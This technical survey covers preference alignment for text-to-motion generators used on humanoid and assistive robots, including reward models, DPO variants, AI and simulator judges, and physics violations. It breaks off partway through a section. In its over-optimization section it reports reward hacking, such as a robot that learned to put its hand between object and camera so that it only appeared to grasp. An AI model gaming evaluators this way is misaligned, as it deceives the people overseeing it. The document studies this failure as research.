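# Preference alignment of motion generators for humanoid and assistive robots

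## How generated motion drives a robot and what people can want from it

A motion generator is a model that turns a line of text, a target position or an example clip into a sequence of body poses. Researchers developed such models mainly for animation, games and virtual avatars, then began to connect them to humanoid robots. Related methods adjust how a walking exoskeleton steps or how a robot arm brings food to someone's mouth. Preference alignment trains a model further on judgments about which of two outputs, such as two chatbot answers, is better. "Better" is harder to define when the output moves a machine that stands beside a person or holds her by the arm. A movement can look natural, reveal its purpose, avoid injury or put someone at ease, and one that does one of these well may do another badly.

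### From a sentence to a moving robot

Suppose someone types "walk forward and wave" for a Unitree G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid with 29 motorized joints. In *Sample, Simulate, Select*, Memmesheimer and Behnke (2026) build a pipeline for such commands from a generator, a retargeting program and a whole-body controller, all publicly available.

Most current generators are diffusion models or token models. A diffusion model starts from random noise in the shape of a motion and removes the noise in many small steps, each guided by an encoding of the text instruction. *ECHO* (2026) runs a diffusion model on a remote server and leaves out the text at random during training, so the model learns to predict with and without it. At run time, the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predictions to make the motion follow the instruction more closely. A token model learns a vocabulary of short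 movement fragments and composes a motion from them, much as a language model composes text from words.

Memmesheimer and Behnke use MoMask, a token model that outputs the positions of 22 body joints 20 times a second. This output is kinematic motion, meaning poses over time. Five seconds of walking and waving come to 6,600 numbers, none of which is a force, a weight or a coefficient of friction. The figure may slide on planted feet, hover, or lean where no real body could balance. These errors are called physics violations. In *PhysMoDPO*, Zhang, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) describe the motions a given body can perform as a subset of those a generator can output, and ordinary training on recorded human movement does not explicitly keep samples within that subset. Sampling is also random, so the same sentence produces a different walk each time, and preference learning depends on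 this variety for alternatives to compare.

Retargeting then fits the human motion to the robot. *Retargeting Matters* (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, 2025) explains that the two bodies differ in bone length, joint range, mass distribution and actuation. Copying the human joint angles often leaves the robot floating, sliding or sunk into the floor. Most retargeting programs therefore solve an inverse-kinematics problem, searching for joint angles within the robot's limits that bring its hands, feet and other key parts as close as possible to the rescaled positions of the human's. Memmesheimer and Behnke instead preserve the direction of each limb. If the human forearm points up and slightly outward, the robot's forearm does too, but it keeps its own length.

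Either way, some of the original motion is lost. Twenty-two points specify where a wrist is but not how the hand is turned, so the palm of a waving hand faces whichever way the retargeting program sets by default. *PAMoR* (2026), which concerns emotionally expressive movement, raises the more serious objection that retargeting alters the postures and speeds that convey emotion, so a motion generated to look cheerful may not look cheerful on the robot. PAMoR and ECHO avoid retargeting at run time by retargeting the training data once, in advance, so that the generator works directly in the robot's own format. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) goes further and passes the generator's internal representation to the controller without decoding it into an explicit motion. But the robot may still be unable to carry out a motion generated in its own format. *GenTrack* (Ling, Yu and colleagues,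 2026) points out that a clip can be well formed in every frame and still fail when a foot lands or lifts.

The last stage is the whole-body controller, which takes the robot's current state and the next piece of the reference motion fifty times a second and outputs motor commands. Developers train it in simulation by reinforcement learning, with a reward for staying close to the reference. When the reference would topple the robot, the controller either departs from it or follows it and the robot falls. According to Memmesheimer and Behnke, a controller can smooth an infeasible motion but cannot plan a different one. Zhang and colleagues measure how much the controller changes a motion by the squared distance between the reference and the resulting motion. Staying upright is a weak test of whether the robot followed the reference, because a robot told to jump can pass it by keeping both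 feet on the floor.

So one command produces at least three versions of a motion: generated, retargeted and executed. A person who rates the generated version on a screen may be rating a movement that the robot never makes. Memmesheimer and Behnke's pipeline also receives no input from a camera or other outward-facing sensor, so the reference motion doesn't account for bystanders or chairs, which matters for any task near people.

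### Learning from comparisons

People can choose the better of two waving motions in a few seconds, but writing a formula for a good one is hard. DeepMind (2017) described a system that uses such choices instead of a hand-written goal. A neural network, the "reward predictor", learned to score motion from people's feedback, and a simulated robot then practiced to raise its scores. Teaching it a backflip took about 900 pieces of human feedback.

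The raw material in most later work is the preference pair: two motions made under the same condition, one marked as better. The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each motion $x$ under condition $c$ a hidden score $r(c,x)$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $x_1$ to $x_2$ at

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c)=\frac{e^{r(c,x_1)}}{e^{r(c,x_1)}+e^{r(c,x_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(c,x_1)-r(c,x_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

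If two motions score 2 and 1, the first wins with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 95% when the first motion scores 3 points higher.

Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because only the difference counts. A high score therefore means that a motion is better than the alternatives, but not necessarily good enough for a robot near people. If both candidates would bruise somebody, one can still score higher than the other. The formula also assumes a single scale. If half the judges prefer one motion for its looks and the other half prefer its rival for its gentleness, the best-fitting scores are equal, just as they would be if the judges were evenly split by choosing at random.

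A reward model is a network $r_\phi$ that learns to produce these scores, including for motions that no one has judged. Training minimizes $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(c,x_w)-r_\phi(c,x_l))$, where $x_w$ is the winner of a pair and $x_l$ the loser. If the network scores the winner at 2 and the loser at 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and its gradient with respect to the score difference is nearly three times as large.

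Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to change the generator. The generator produces motions, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper on language models, state the standard objective, which in the notation used here is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(c,x)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

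The first term rewards high scores. The second is a penalty that grows as the trained generator $\pi_\theta$ drifts from the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the generator from before this stage. $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the score. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a small $\beta$ lets the score dominate and reduces variety and stability, while a large one keeps the generator close to the reference and limits how much the score can improve.

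Rafailov and colleagues found that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best generator multiplies the reference probability of each motion by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving that equation for $r$ expresses the score through the generator's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the condition. Both motions in a pair share the condition, so the extra term cancels when the expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

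$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,x_w,x_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the loss that training minimizes, $\theta$ is the generator's adjustable parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. Each entry contains a condition $c$, such as a sentence, a winning motion $x_w$ and a losing motion $x_l$. $\pi_\theta(x\mid c)$ is the probability that the generator being trained produces motion $x$ given $c$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)$ is the same probability for the frozen reference. $\log$ is the natural logarithm, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and $\beta$ is the coefficient from the previous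 objective.

At the start the two generators are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss on every pair is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser. With $\beta=0.5$, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.69, the implied chance that the winner is preferred rises from one half to two thirds, and the loss drops to 0.41. Pairs that the generator currently ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on its parameter updates.

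DPO has to be adapted for diffusion generators because their $\pi_\theta(x\mid c)$ is impractical to compute. A token model gives this probability as a product of the probabilities of successive tokens, but a diffusion model can reach the same final motion along countless denoising paths, which would all have to be added up. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* derives the usual substitute, Diffusion-DPO, which adds the same random noise to the winner and the loser and compares the trained model's errors in predicting that noise with the reference's. Relative to the reference, training lowers the model's error on the winner and raises it on the loser.

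### Over-optimization

Each of these methods trains a generator to score well on an approximate measure of what people want. Over-optimization, which many papers call reward hacking, occurs when training keeps raising that score while the motion gets further from what people want. *EasyTune* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a prompt in which a person stands up, lifts the right foot and sets it back down. An over-trained generator may produce a figure that lifts its foot again and again, since every lift improves the measured match with "lifts their right foot". *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) uses the term "motion collapse" for video editing in which the reward rises as movement disappears. The same risk applies to robots, because a figure that barely moves is easy for a controller to follow and unlikely to hit anyone.

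Human evaluators can be exploited in the same way. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences*, an early account of training on human feedback, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp them. The evaluators could not see depth. In this case, OpenAI added thick white lines to the image to help them judge it, and did not change the learning method.

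Tan and colleagues recommend using the drift penalty and stopping training early. Both limit how much training changes the generator, but neither ensures that the changes are improvements. Checking that requires a measure not used in training. Ling and colleagues, for example, evaluate text match and variety, which they keep out of their reward.

### Four criteria and one mug

Four criteria recur in work on robots near people. Realism is how much a movement looks like something a living body would do, without violating physics. Legibility is how early and how surely an observer can tell the robot's goal from its movement, and researchers have defined it with a formula over the goals an observer might infer. It differs from predictability, which is how well a movement matches the expectations of someone who already knows the goal. Physical safety is a low risk of injury, which engineers assess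 through quantities such as contact force and speed. It depends partly on compliance, which is how readily the robot yields when it pushes or is pushed. Social comfort is how at ease a person feels with the robot's distance, speed and manner. It includes perceived safety, which can be higher or lower than the measured risk suggests.

All four presuppose that the robot does what it was told. *MotionRFT* (2026), a paper on text-to-motion models, trains a reward model to score separately how well a motion matches the text, how realistic it is and how much people prefer it. The separation is useful, but it leaves "preference" as its own category without explaining why people prefer some motions to others.

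A woman at a kitchen table with her brother asks a home robot to hand her a mug from the counter. The robot's motion generator produces four candidate motions, each of which would get the mug to her.

| Candidate | What the robot does | Best on | Who is placed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent reach | Turns and extends its arm at an ordinary human pace | Realism | Anyone watching a video |
| Wide reach | Swings the arm toward her side early, farther than necessary | Legibility | The brother, who did not hear the request |
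| Yielding reach | Moves slowly with joints that give way at a touch, the mug low and away from her face | Physical safety | A force sensor, or her hand on the mug |
| Distant stop | Approaches in full view, halts well short of her and waits for her to take the mug | Social comfort | The woman herself |

A panel watching four video clips will probably choose the fluent reach. Its members cannot credit a soft arm, because a stiff arm and a soft one can follow the same path and look identical until someone bumps into them. The brother quickly learns from the wide reach that the mug is not for him. His sister already knows that, and the same swing may look odd to her. She can say whether the robot came too close, but not how hard its arm would have hit her. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, note that people read a humanoid's gaze, posture and motion as signals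 of intent, so even a robot that could not hurt her might alarm her.

Adding more judges does not resolve the disagreement. Suppose 60 people compare the fluent reach with the yielding reach on video and all choose the fluent one, while 40 others take the mug from the robot's hand and all choose the yielding one. A reward model fitted to the pooled votes gives the fluent reach a 60% chance of winning, but this reflects only the share of judges who watched video, since each group was unanimous. If a winner had to be better on every criterion, these four motions would yield no preference pairs, because each is best at something. Designers can also handle physical safety separately by discarding every motion that exceeds a fixed limit on contact force before anyone compares the rest, but that limit has to come from a source other than preference data.

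Researchers have used very different judges of motion. Some ask viewers to compare animated figures. Others use a physics simulator, which can detect a fall or a sliding foot but not whether anyone minds. Still others ask observers to guess which object an arm is reaching for, or ask pedestrians to rate a robot that passes them in a corridor. The judge may also be in physical contact with the robot, such as a person whom a humanoid hugs or helps out of a chair, an exoskeleton wearer who feels each step through her own legs, or someone who cannot eat without the robot's help and has to open her mouth to the fork. At a public show, the people at risk are a crowd that includes children, and nobody collects their preferences beforehand.

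## Viewers judging animated figures: MotionPercept and MotionCritic

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024), by a team from Peking University and Huawei, introduced MotionPercept, the first large-scale dataset of human preferences about motion. Ten people recruited through an annotation company answered 18,260 questions about 73,040 generated motions. An earlier metric, MoBERT, was based on ratings of about 1,400 motions. For each MotionPercept question, the viewers picked the most natural of several animated figures, judging only realism. The team trained a reward model, MotionCritic, on the answers and used it to improve a generator.

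### Ten annotators and a list of faults

Most of the clips came from MDM, a diffusion model that the team prompted with action labels such as "drink" or "rope-skipping". For each question, the team ran MDM four times on the same label with different starting noise, which gave four clips of 60 frames, or two and a half seconds each. Annotators watched the four clips side by side and either chose the best one or answered "all good" or "all bad". They judged the movement without seeing the label, so a graceful walk generated for "sit" could win. A smaller share of the clips came from FLAME, a text-to-motion model with steadier but less varied output. For these, annotators picked the worst clip instead of the best.

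Each MDM answer yields three preference pairs, because the chosen clip is preferred to each of the other three. The team trained the critic on 46,740 such pairs and kept 5,823 for testing.

The annotators were five men and five women with no special background. They received a written guide with video examples of six faults to reject: an unnatural pose, a posture human joints don't allow, erratic or stuttering movement, body parts that pass through each other, a tilt that would make a real person fall, and drifting instead of walking. They had to pass a pilot test. An expert then inspected a tenth of every batch, and if fewer than 90% of the inspected answers matched the expert's own, the annotators redid the whole batch. The team revised the guide when these checks revealed problems.

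To measure agreement, all ten annotators independently answered the same 312 questions. They were unanimous on 82% of them, and any two annotators agreed on about 90%. In the full dataset, annotators answered "all good" or "all bad" to only 2.3% of questions. The team attributes the agreement to a universal human sensitivity to living movement, citing psychological research going back to 1973.

The annotators' shared instructions could also explain their agreement. The consensus test can't rule this out, because everyone who took it had studied the same list of faults and no untrained group answered the same questions. When the team split the data by annotator, so that the critic was tested only on people whose answers it had never seen, its accuracy fell from 85.07% to 80.13%. The ten annotators therefore differed in their judgments, although most of what the critic had learned still applied.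 Separately, five student volunteers who had not worked on the dataset compared recorded human motions that the critic had sorted into five groups, and their choices followed the critic's order. That would be unlikely if the preferences came only from the instructions. Most likely, people largely agree on gross faults such as a twitching limb, and the instructions decided the closer comparisons.

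Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view from their own labeling in *Exploring Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Preference*. They found that high agreement depended on recruiting labelers with similar experience of generative models. Their six labelers, all graduate students in computer science, agreed on 42 of 50 samples.

The guide defined "better" using six faults. None of them concerns whether a movement is gentle, easy to read or considerate of someone nearby, and an annotator who found a stride menacing had no way to record that.

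### What the critic learned to notice

MotionCritic takes the rotations of 24 joints and the position of the body in every frame, averages its internal features over time, and outputs one number. Its loss is the reward-model loss from the previous section without the condition $c$, so the critic cannot penalize a motion for showing the wrong action.

The team then measured how often the critic and a range of older measures picked the same winner as the annotators. Guessing would score 50%. The FLAME column comes from a separate set of 804 motions judged by another person. The team had trained the critic only on MDM clips.

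| Measure | What it looks at | Agreement, MDM clips | Agreement, FLAME clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionCritic | Learned from the annotators' choices | 85.07% | 81.43% |
| Person-ground contact | Whether the body touches the ground | 71.78% | 69.82% |
| Jerk | How abruptly acceleration changes | 65.48% | 65.84% |
| Physical foot contact | Whether the body's acceleration fits its foot contacts | 64.79% | 66.00% |
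| Foot-floor penetration | Feet sinking below the floor | 53.61% | 55.56% |
| MoBERT | Learned from an earlier set of ratings | 49.40% | 52.40% |

The critic has a large lead over the simpler rules, and it still leads when the generator changes. Its score also seems to capture most of what those rules measure. When the researchers gave a small network the critic's score together with acceleration, jerk, ground contact and physical foot contact, the network reached 85.17%, against 84.96% for the critic alone on the same pairs. But on clips of sitting, the critic agreed with the annotators only 86.0% of the time, while ground contact agreed with them 90.1% of the time.

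Foot-floor penetration predicts viewers' choices only slightly better than chance, which is surprising for such an obvious violation of physics. Perhaps viewers overlook it, since a foot two centimeters under the floor is hard to see in a small video. Or perhaps the clips seldom differed in it. If all four figures keep their feet above the floor, or all four sink equally, a penetration measure cannot rank them, and its accuracy approaches 50% however much viewers care. The overall percentage fits both explanations. Computing agreement only on pairs with a clear difference in depth would help separate them. The results by action slightly favor the second explanation, because penetration did best on sitting clips, at 59.9%, where much of the body is near the floor and ground contact also mattered most. The guide may also have played a part, since its example of a collision is a hand sunk into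 a leg and none of its six faults is a foot below the ground.

*The Quest for Generalizable Motion Generation* (2025) later put the question to viewers directly, having annotators rate each video from 0 to 2 on ground penetration alone to check automatic measures of the same fault. The distinction matters less for a robot. Either way, the critic's training would have done little to make it penalize sunken feet, and a controller that follows a reference motion with this fault will press the robot's foot into the floor.

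When the critic is wrong, the margin is usually small. The average gap between the two scores was 4.75 points in pairs it ranked correctly and 1.84 in pairs it ranked incorrectly. But in one pair it scored the motion viewers had rejected 11.73 points higher, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means near certainty that viewers would prefer it. The researchers also found the scores "bumpy", meaning that small disturbances to a natural motion can change its score steeply. They say this makes the critic sensitive to subtle faults but harder to use for training.

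### Fine-tuning against the critic

The team used the critic to fine-tune an MDM model that had already trained for 350,000 steps. Each iteration has two parts. The first is an ordinary MDM training step on a labeled recording of a person. In the second, the model starts from noise and removes it up to a randomly chosen point, then jumps straight to a prediction of the finished motion. The critic scores that prediction, and the update changes the model so that the score rises. Computing gradients only through the final jump keeps the procedure cheap. The full loss is

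$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MDM}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Critic}}+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MDM}}$ is the original training loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Critic}}$ rewards a high critic score, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalizes change, and the weights are $\lambda=0.001$ and $\mu=1$.

The penalty on change compares each predicted motion with the prediction from the previous iteration, whereas standard preference training compares the generator with a frozen copy of itself. The penalty therefore limits how much the model changes at each step but not the total change, which may become large over 800 steps. Only the ordinary training step on recordings counteracts this drift.

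As a second safeguard, motions that score above 12, roughly the highest score of any recorded motion, stop contributing to the update. The researchers report that without this ceiling, models inflated the scores of a few motions, which raised the average score while overall quality got worse.

Besides the critic's score, they tracked two measures that the critic had no part in. Action accuracy is the share of generated motions that a classifier recognizes as the intended action. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a whole collection of generated motions with a collection of recorded ones. A neural network turns every motion into a list of features, and the formula compares the mean and spread of the two collections:

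$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_g-\mu_r\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\mu_r$ are the average features of the generated and recorded motions, and $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together. $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is zero when the averages and covariances match exactly. It has no value for a single clip, so it cannot identify which motion is bad.

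| Fine-tuning step | Critic score | Action accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 2.54 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 600 | 2.78 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 700 | 3.45 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 800 | 2.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Over the first 600 steps, the critic's score rises by more than four points and accuracy does not change. Over the next 100 steps, the score rises from 2.78 to its highest value, 3.45, but accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.92 and FID triples from 0.18 to 0.54. This looks like over-optimization, because the learned score rises while two independent measures get worse.

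The volunteers' votes complicate that interpretation. They compared motions from five stages of fine-tuning, and according to the paper their preference for the later ones kept growing throughout. FID may also be a poor measure here because its reference recordings, from the HumanAct12 collection, are flawed. In 120 comparisons, viewers preferred MDM's generated motion 62.5% of the time and the HumanAct12 recording only 15.8%. A generator whose motions become less like these recordings could therefore be improving.

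The loss of accuracy is harder to excuse. Neither the volunteers nor the annotators could see the labels, so the volunteers would still have voted for a figure that moved well but was no longer drinking or throwing as instructed. Fine-tuning may therefore have kept improving realism, as these viewers understood it, after it had begun to make the figures follow the instruction less well. The last row of the table also suggests some overall deterioration, since the critic's score is slightly lower at step 800 than at step 600 and accuracy is ten points lower.

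*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* warns users to treat the critic as an evaluation metric or as a training loss, "but not for both simultaneously". Once a generator has been trained to raise the critic's score, a high score shows only that the training worked. The volunteers' votes are better evidence that the motions improved, and collecting a few hundred takes far less work than building the original dataset.

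### Labels from students and from recordings

In 2024, Sheng and colleagues instead asked labelers which of two motions better matched a written prompt. They collected 3,528 pairs from MotionGPT, a model that generates motion as tokens. The labelers skipped 1,312 pairs (37%) because neither motion was a reasonable attempt, which left 2,216 usable comparisons. They also recorded how much better the preferred motion was.

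With so few pairs, reinforcement learning against a reward model went badly. The reward model's error on its training pairs fell to zero while its error on new pairs rose. The generator then found sequences of movement tokens that were wildly improbable under the original model and that the reward model scored highly. DPO, which needs no reward model, worked better. The best results came from a variant called IPO, whose loss in the notation used here is

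$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_w\mid c)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}{\pi_\theta(x_l\mid c)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w\mid c)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}.$$

Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss a little by pushing the winner and loser further apart, so if a pair has only ever had one verdict, nothing limits the gap. IPO sets a finite target for it. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Sheng and colleagues used, the target is a log-odds increase of 5, so the pressure ends once the odds of the winner over the loser have grown about 148-fold.

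Their main automatic measure was retrieval precision, which is how often a matching network ranks the right description first for a generated motion. DPO raised it from 40.5% to 42.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 41.5%. FID got worse under both methods, yet two labelers who compared outputs on 50 new prompts preferred the DPO version. Variety among motions generated from the same text dropped by more than a quarter. A fifth of the pairs produced nearly the whole gain in precision, and most of the benefit came from pairs marked "better" or "much better", so a small set of clear comparisons may be more useful than a large set of close ones.

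In *SoPo*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collect no new comparisons. The winner in each of their pairs is a recorded human motion. The loser is the worst match to the text among two to four generated candidates, as scored by TMR, a network trained to match motions with descriptions. If that candidate still scores above a threshold, the method discards it and trains on the recording alone, so the generator does not learn to avoid acceptable motions. Fine-tuning took 100 minutes on one graphics card. On a strong diffusion model, it raised retrieval precision from 50.4% to 52.8% and cut FID from 0.450 to 0.174.

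*SoPo* describes its result as "human-preferred" motion, but it assumes that people always prefer a recording to a generated clip. Its main dataset, HumanML3D, draws partly on HumanAct12, and viewers preferred generated motion to HumanAct12 recordings in most of the comparisons above. Those viewers did not see the text, so the recordings may still match their descriptions better. Retrieval precision also comes from a learned matching network, which is closely related to the model that chose the losing clips. Tan and colleagues did have annotators judge whether 500 motions followed words such as "left" and "right", and they ran a separate user study that, according to the paper, found no reward hacking. They acknowledge that reward models for motion generalize poorly beyond the datasets used to train them.

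### AI systems as judges

A matching network can also choose both the winner and the loser in each pair. *MoDiPO* (2024) generates a batch of motions for each prompt, ranks them with two such networks and takes its winners and losers from the ranking. Tan and colleagues' *EasyTune* likewise trains its reward model on automatically mined pairs.

In *AToM*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4V, a general model that accepts images, to score generated motions. They rendered 47,100 MotionGPT outputs as video and sent GPT-4V every eighth frame with the prompt and a scoring rule. The rules cover whether every action in the prompt appears, whether the actions come in the right order and whether a repeated action occurs the right number of times. They built 80,000 preference pairs from the scores. No rule covers naturalness, and the sampled frames don't show a jerk or slip that happens between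 them.

AToM includes the most direct check of AI labels against human ones. On the 2,216 usable pairs from Sheng and colleagues, GPT-4V chose the same winner as the human labeler 69.77% of the time, compared with 66.11% for an older matching network, a difference of 81 pairs. Sheng's students agreed with each other on 84% of a much smaller sample, so GPT-4V's agreement rate was somewhat more than halfway between chance (50%) and theirs.

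Labels of that quality were still useful. AToM's generator, trained on about 3,500 pairs, the same number as in the human dataset, matched the text about as closely as one trained on the human labels, by an automatic distance measure (3.943 against 3.947). In a test with 50 participants, people preferred its motions to those of the original MotionGPT in 70% to 84% of comparisons, depending on which of the three properties scored by GPT-4V they were judging. Results were better with 2,000 pairs than with 10,000, which Han and colleagues attributed to noise in the larger set.

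*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. GPT-5-mini compares two runs using sampled states, without video. It ranks them three times with separate prompts, for how well the robot keeps to its commanded speed, how stable it is and how smoothly it moves. A model with three outputs learns these rankings, and a weighted sum combines the outputs. The robot's reward at each moment is the change in that sum since the previous moment. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they still choose how to trade off the three goals. On flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles, the resulting controllers did as well as or better than ones trained on an expert's reward formula.

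GPT-5-mini agreed with the expert's formula more often when asked about speed, stability and smoothness separately. On 100 pairs of runs, its rankings matched the formula's 88% of the time for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness, compared with 63% for a single overall question. No person compared the runs, and the prompts describe much of what the formula computes, such as small roll and pitch and little change between successive actions. The results therefore show that a language model can apply a written standard to numbers, but not whether anyone would prefer to walk beside the resulting robot.

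Chen and colleagues compare their method with LAPP, which asks a language model for one overall ranking and adds the learned reward to a hand-written one. LAPP failed to learn useful walking in this comparison, but they had removed the hand-written reward, so the result is weak evidence of how LAPP performs as designed. They also describe DAPPER, which uses a model that reads images to judge walking stability and selects its queries to reduce cost. They consider such feedback still expensive and poor at judging exact speed.

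### From clips to robot motion

Newer systems rely less on viewers to judge physics. *HY-Motion 1.0* (2025) first applies DPO to human choices between generated motions, because its developers could not write a formula for quality and fit to the text. It then uses reinforcement learning with explicit penalties for sliding feet and a drifting body. *MotionRFT* keeps a score for human preference but learns realism by distinguishing generated motions from recorded ones.

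All the human judgments so far concern figures on a screen, and the walking robot in MAPL exists only in simulation. *HumanTracker* (2026) comes closer to evaluating a real robot by comparing a humanoid's different attempts to follow the same reference motion. Its HumanScore combines evidence about pose, contact, force and velocity. The paper distinguishes this approach from MotionCritic and from the Motion Turing Test, which uses poses alone to assess whether a humanoid's movement looks human. Force is the important addition because viewers cannot see it in a clip. People may also judge a robot differently when they are in the room with it.

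*ViT-H* (2026), a system that generates humanoid motion from video, builds its preference pairs almost without regard to appearance. It scores candidate motions on several measures and selects the pair with the largest weighted difference in scores. It gives a weight of 10 to whether the controller completed the motion without failing, and a weight of 1 to every other measure.

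## A physics simulator as judge: RLPF and PhysMoDPO

ViT-H is one of several systems that use a physics simulator instead of human viewers to judge generated motions. A whole-body controller attempts each motion on a simulated robot, and the results determine which motions the generator learns to produce more often. This catches falls and sliding feet that viewers can overlook, and a computer can run thousands of attempts in parallel. RLPF (June 2025) and PhysMoDPO (March 2026) developed the idea for humanoids.

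### What physics violations do to a robot

A robot cannot perform a physics violation, so something else happens when its controller tries.

| Violation | In the reference motion | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Floating | The feet hover although nobody has jumped | Gravity pulls the robot down, and its feet land at moments the reference doesn't contain |
| Ground penetration | A foot or the whole body sinks below the floor | The leg pushes against the floor, which can lift or tip the body |
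| Foot sliding | A planted foot drifts sideways | Friction holds the foot while the body moves on, or the foot slips |
| Self-intersection | One limb passes through another | The limbs collide |
| Sudden joint jump | A joint changes angle sharply between two frames | The motor lags behind, and the jolt disturbs the robot's balance |
| Unsupported balance | The body leans where its feet cannot hold it | The robot takes an extra step or falls |

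Araújo and colleagues measured how some of these faults affect a simulated Unitree G1. They converted 21 recorded motions with four retargeting methods and trained a separate controller on each result, without tuning the training to compensate for faults. On 14 of the motions, at least 98% of attempts succeeded with every method. But one method left two dances sunk into the floor, one of them by 60 centimeters, and almost every attempt at them failed. In a stop-and-go run where the legs passed through each other, 20% of attempts succeeded, compared with 100% for a clean version of the run.

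A third dance had sudden jumps at the waist. Its controller succeeded in 96% of attempts in IsaacSim, the simulator where it had trained, but in only 51% in MuJoCo, a second simulator that the team connected to the software used on the real robot. A fault that rarely causes failure in one simulator can therefore cause it about half the time in another.

Some violations are also invisible in the generator's output. Joints are points without thickness, so two arms can pass through each other without any joints touching. *Skeleton2Stage* (2026), a paper on generated dance, reports that motions that look plausible as joint trajectories often show the body passing through itself once a body surface is added.

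### Earlier remedies

*PhysDiff* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2022) corrects a motion while a diffusion model is still generating it. After some of the denoising steps, a controller makes a simulated human figure imitate the model's current estimate of the motion. The simulated result replaces the estimate, and denoising continues. On HumanML3D, this cut physical errors by more than 86% and improved FID by more than 20%. A single correction at the end worked less well, because by then the motion could be too implausible for the controller to repair.

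The method has to run the simulator again for every new motion, and doing so at every step would take too much computation. Simulating early estimates also pushes them further from real human movement, because they resemble an average of many motions, with a body that glides along while its limbs barely move. Adding corrections always reduced the physical violations, but past a certain number the motion began to look less natural, so even in this early system, greater physical plausibility did not always bring greater realism as viewers judge it.

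*PhysibleMDM* (2026), a newer method, also enforces physical constraints at run time, by optimizing the noise from which the diffusion model generates the motion. To check the result, its developers train one controller on the original two-footed jump and another on the optimized version, then compare how closely each follows its reference.

Other researchers changed the generator itself so that its motions would need less correction. *ReinDiffuse* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards for physical plausibility, much as HY-Motion 1.0 later did with its penalties for sliding and drifting. On PhysDiff's measures, it reduced MDM's penetration score from 11.29 to zero and its floating score from 18.88 to 1.13, compared with 1.00 and 2.60 for PhysDiff. But Zhang and colleagues, who developed PhysMoDPO, object that rules about floating and sliding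 miss other problems, such as a center of mass in an impossible place. Morph trains a physics-based model to refine generated motions, then trains the generator on the refined versions. Zhang and colleagues argue that this training may harm the physics-based model if the original motions are too noisy.

Disney Research had already used the robot's controller to train a motion generator in 2024. A simulator can score a motion but provides no gradient to show how the generator should change, so the team trained a network to predict how well the controller would perform a motion and used that prediction as a training loss. RLPF and PhysMoDPO instead run the controller on every candidate motion and train the generator on the results.

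### RLPF: a reward for finishing the motion

*RL from Physical Feedback* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from LLaMA2-7B, a language model that the team extended with a vocabulary of motion tokens. For each instruction, the model generates 20 motions for a human body. To retarget them to the G1 robot, the team first adjusts the proportions of a digital human until 14 of its body parts line up with the robot's at rest. An optimizer then adjusts the digital human's poses to keep those parts aligned as it moves.

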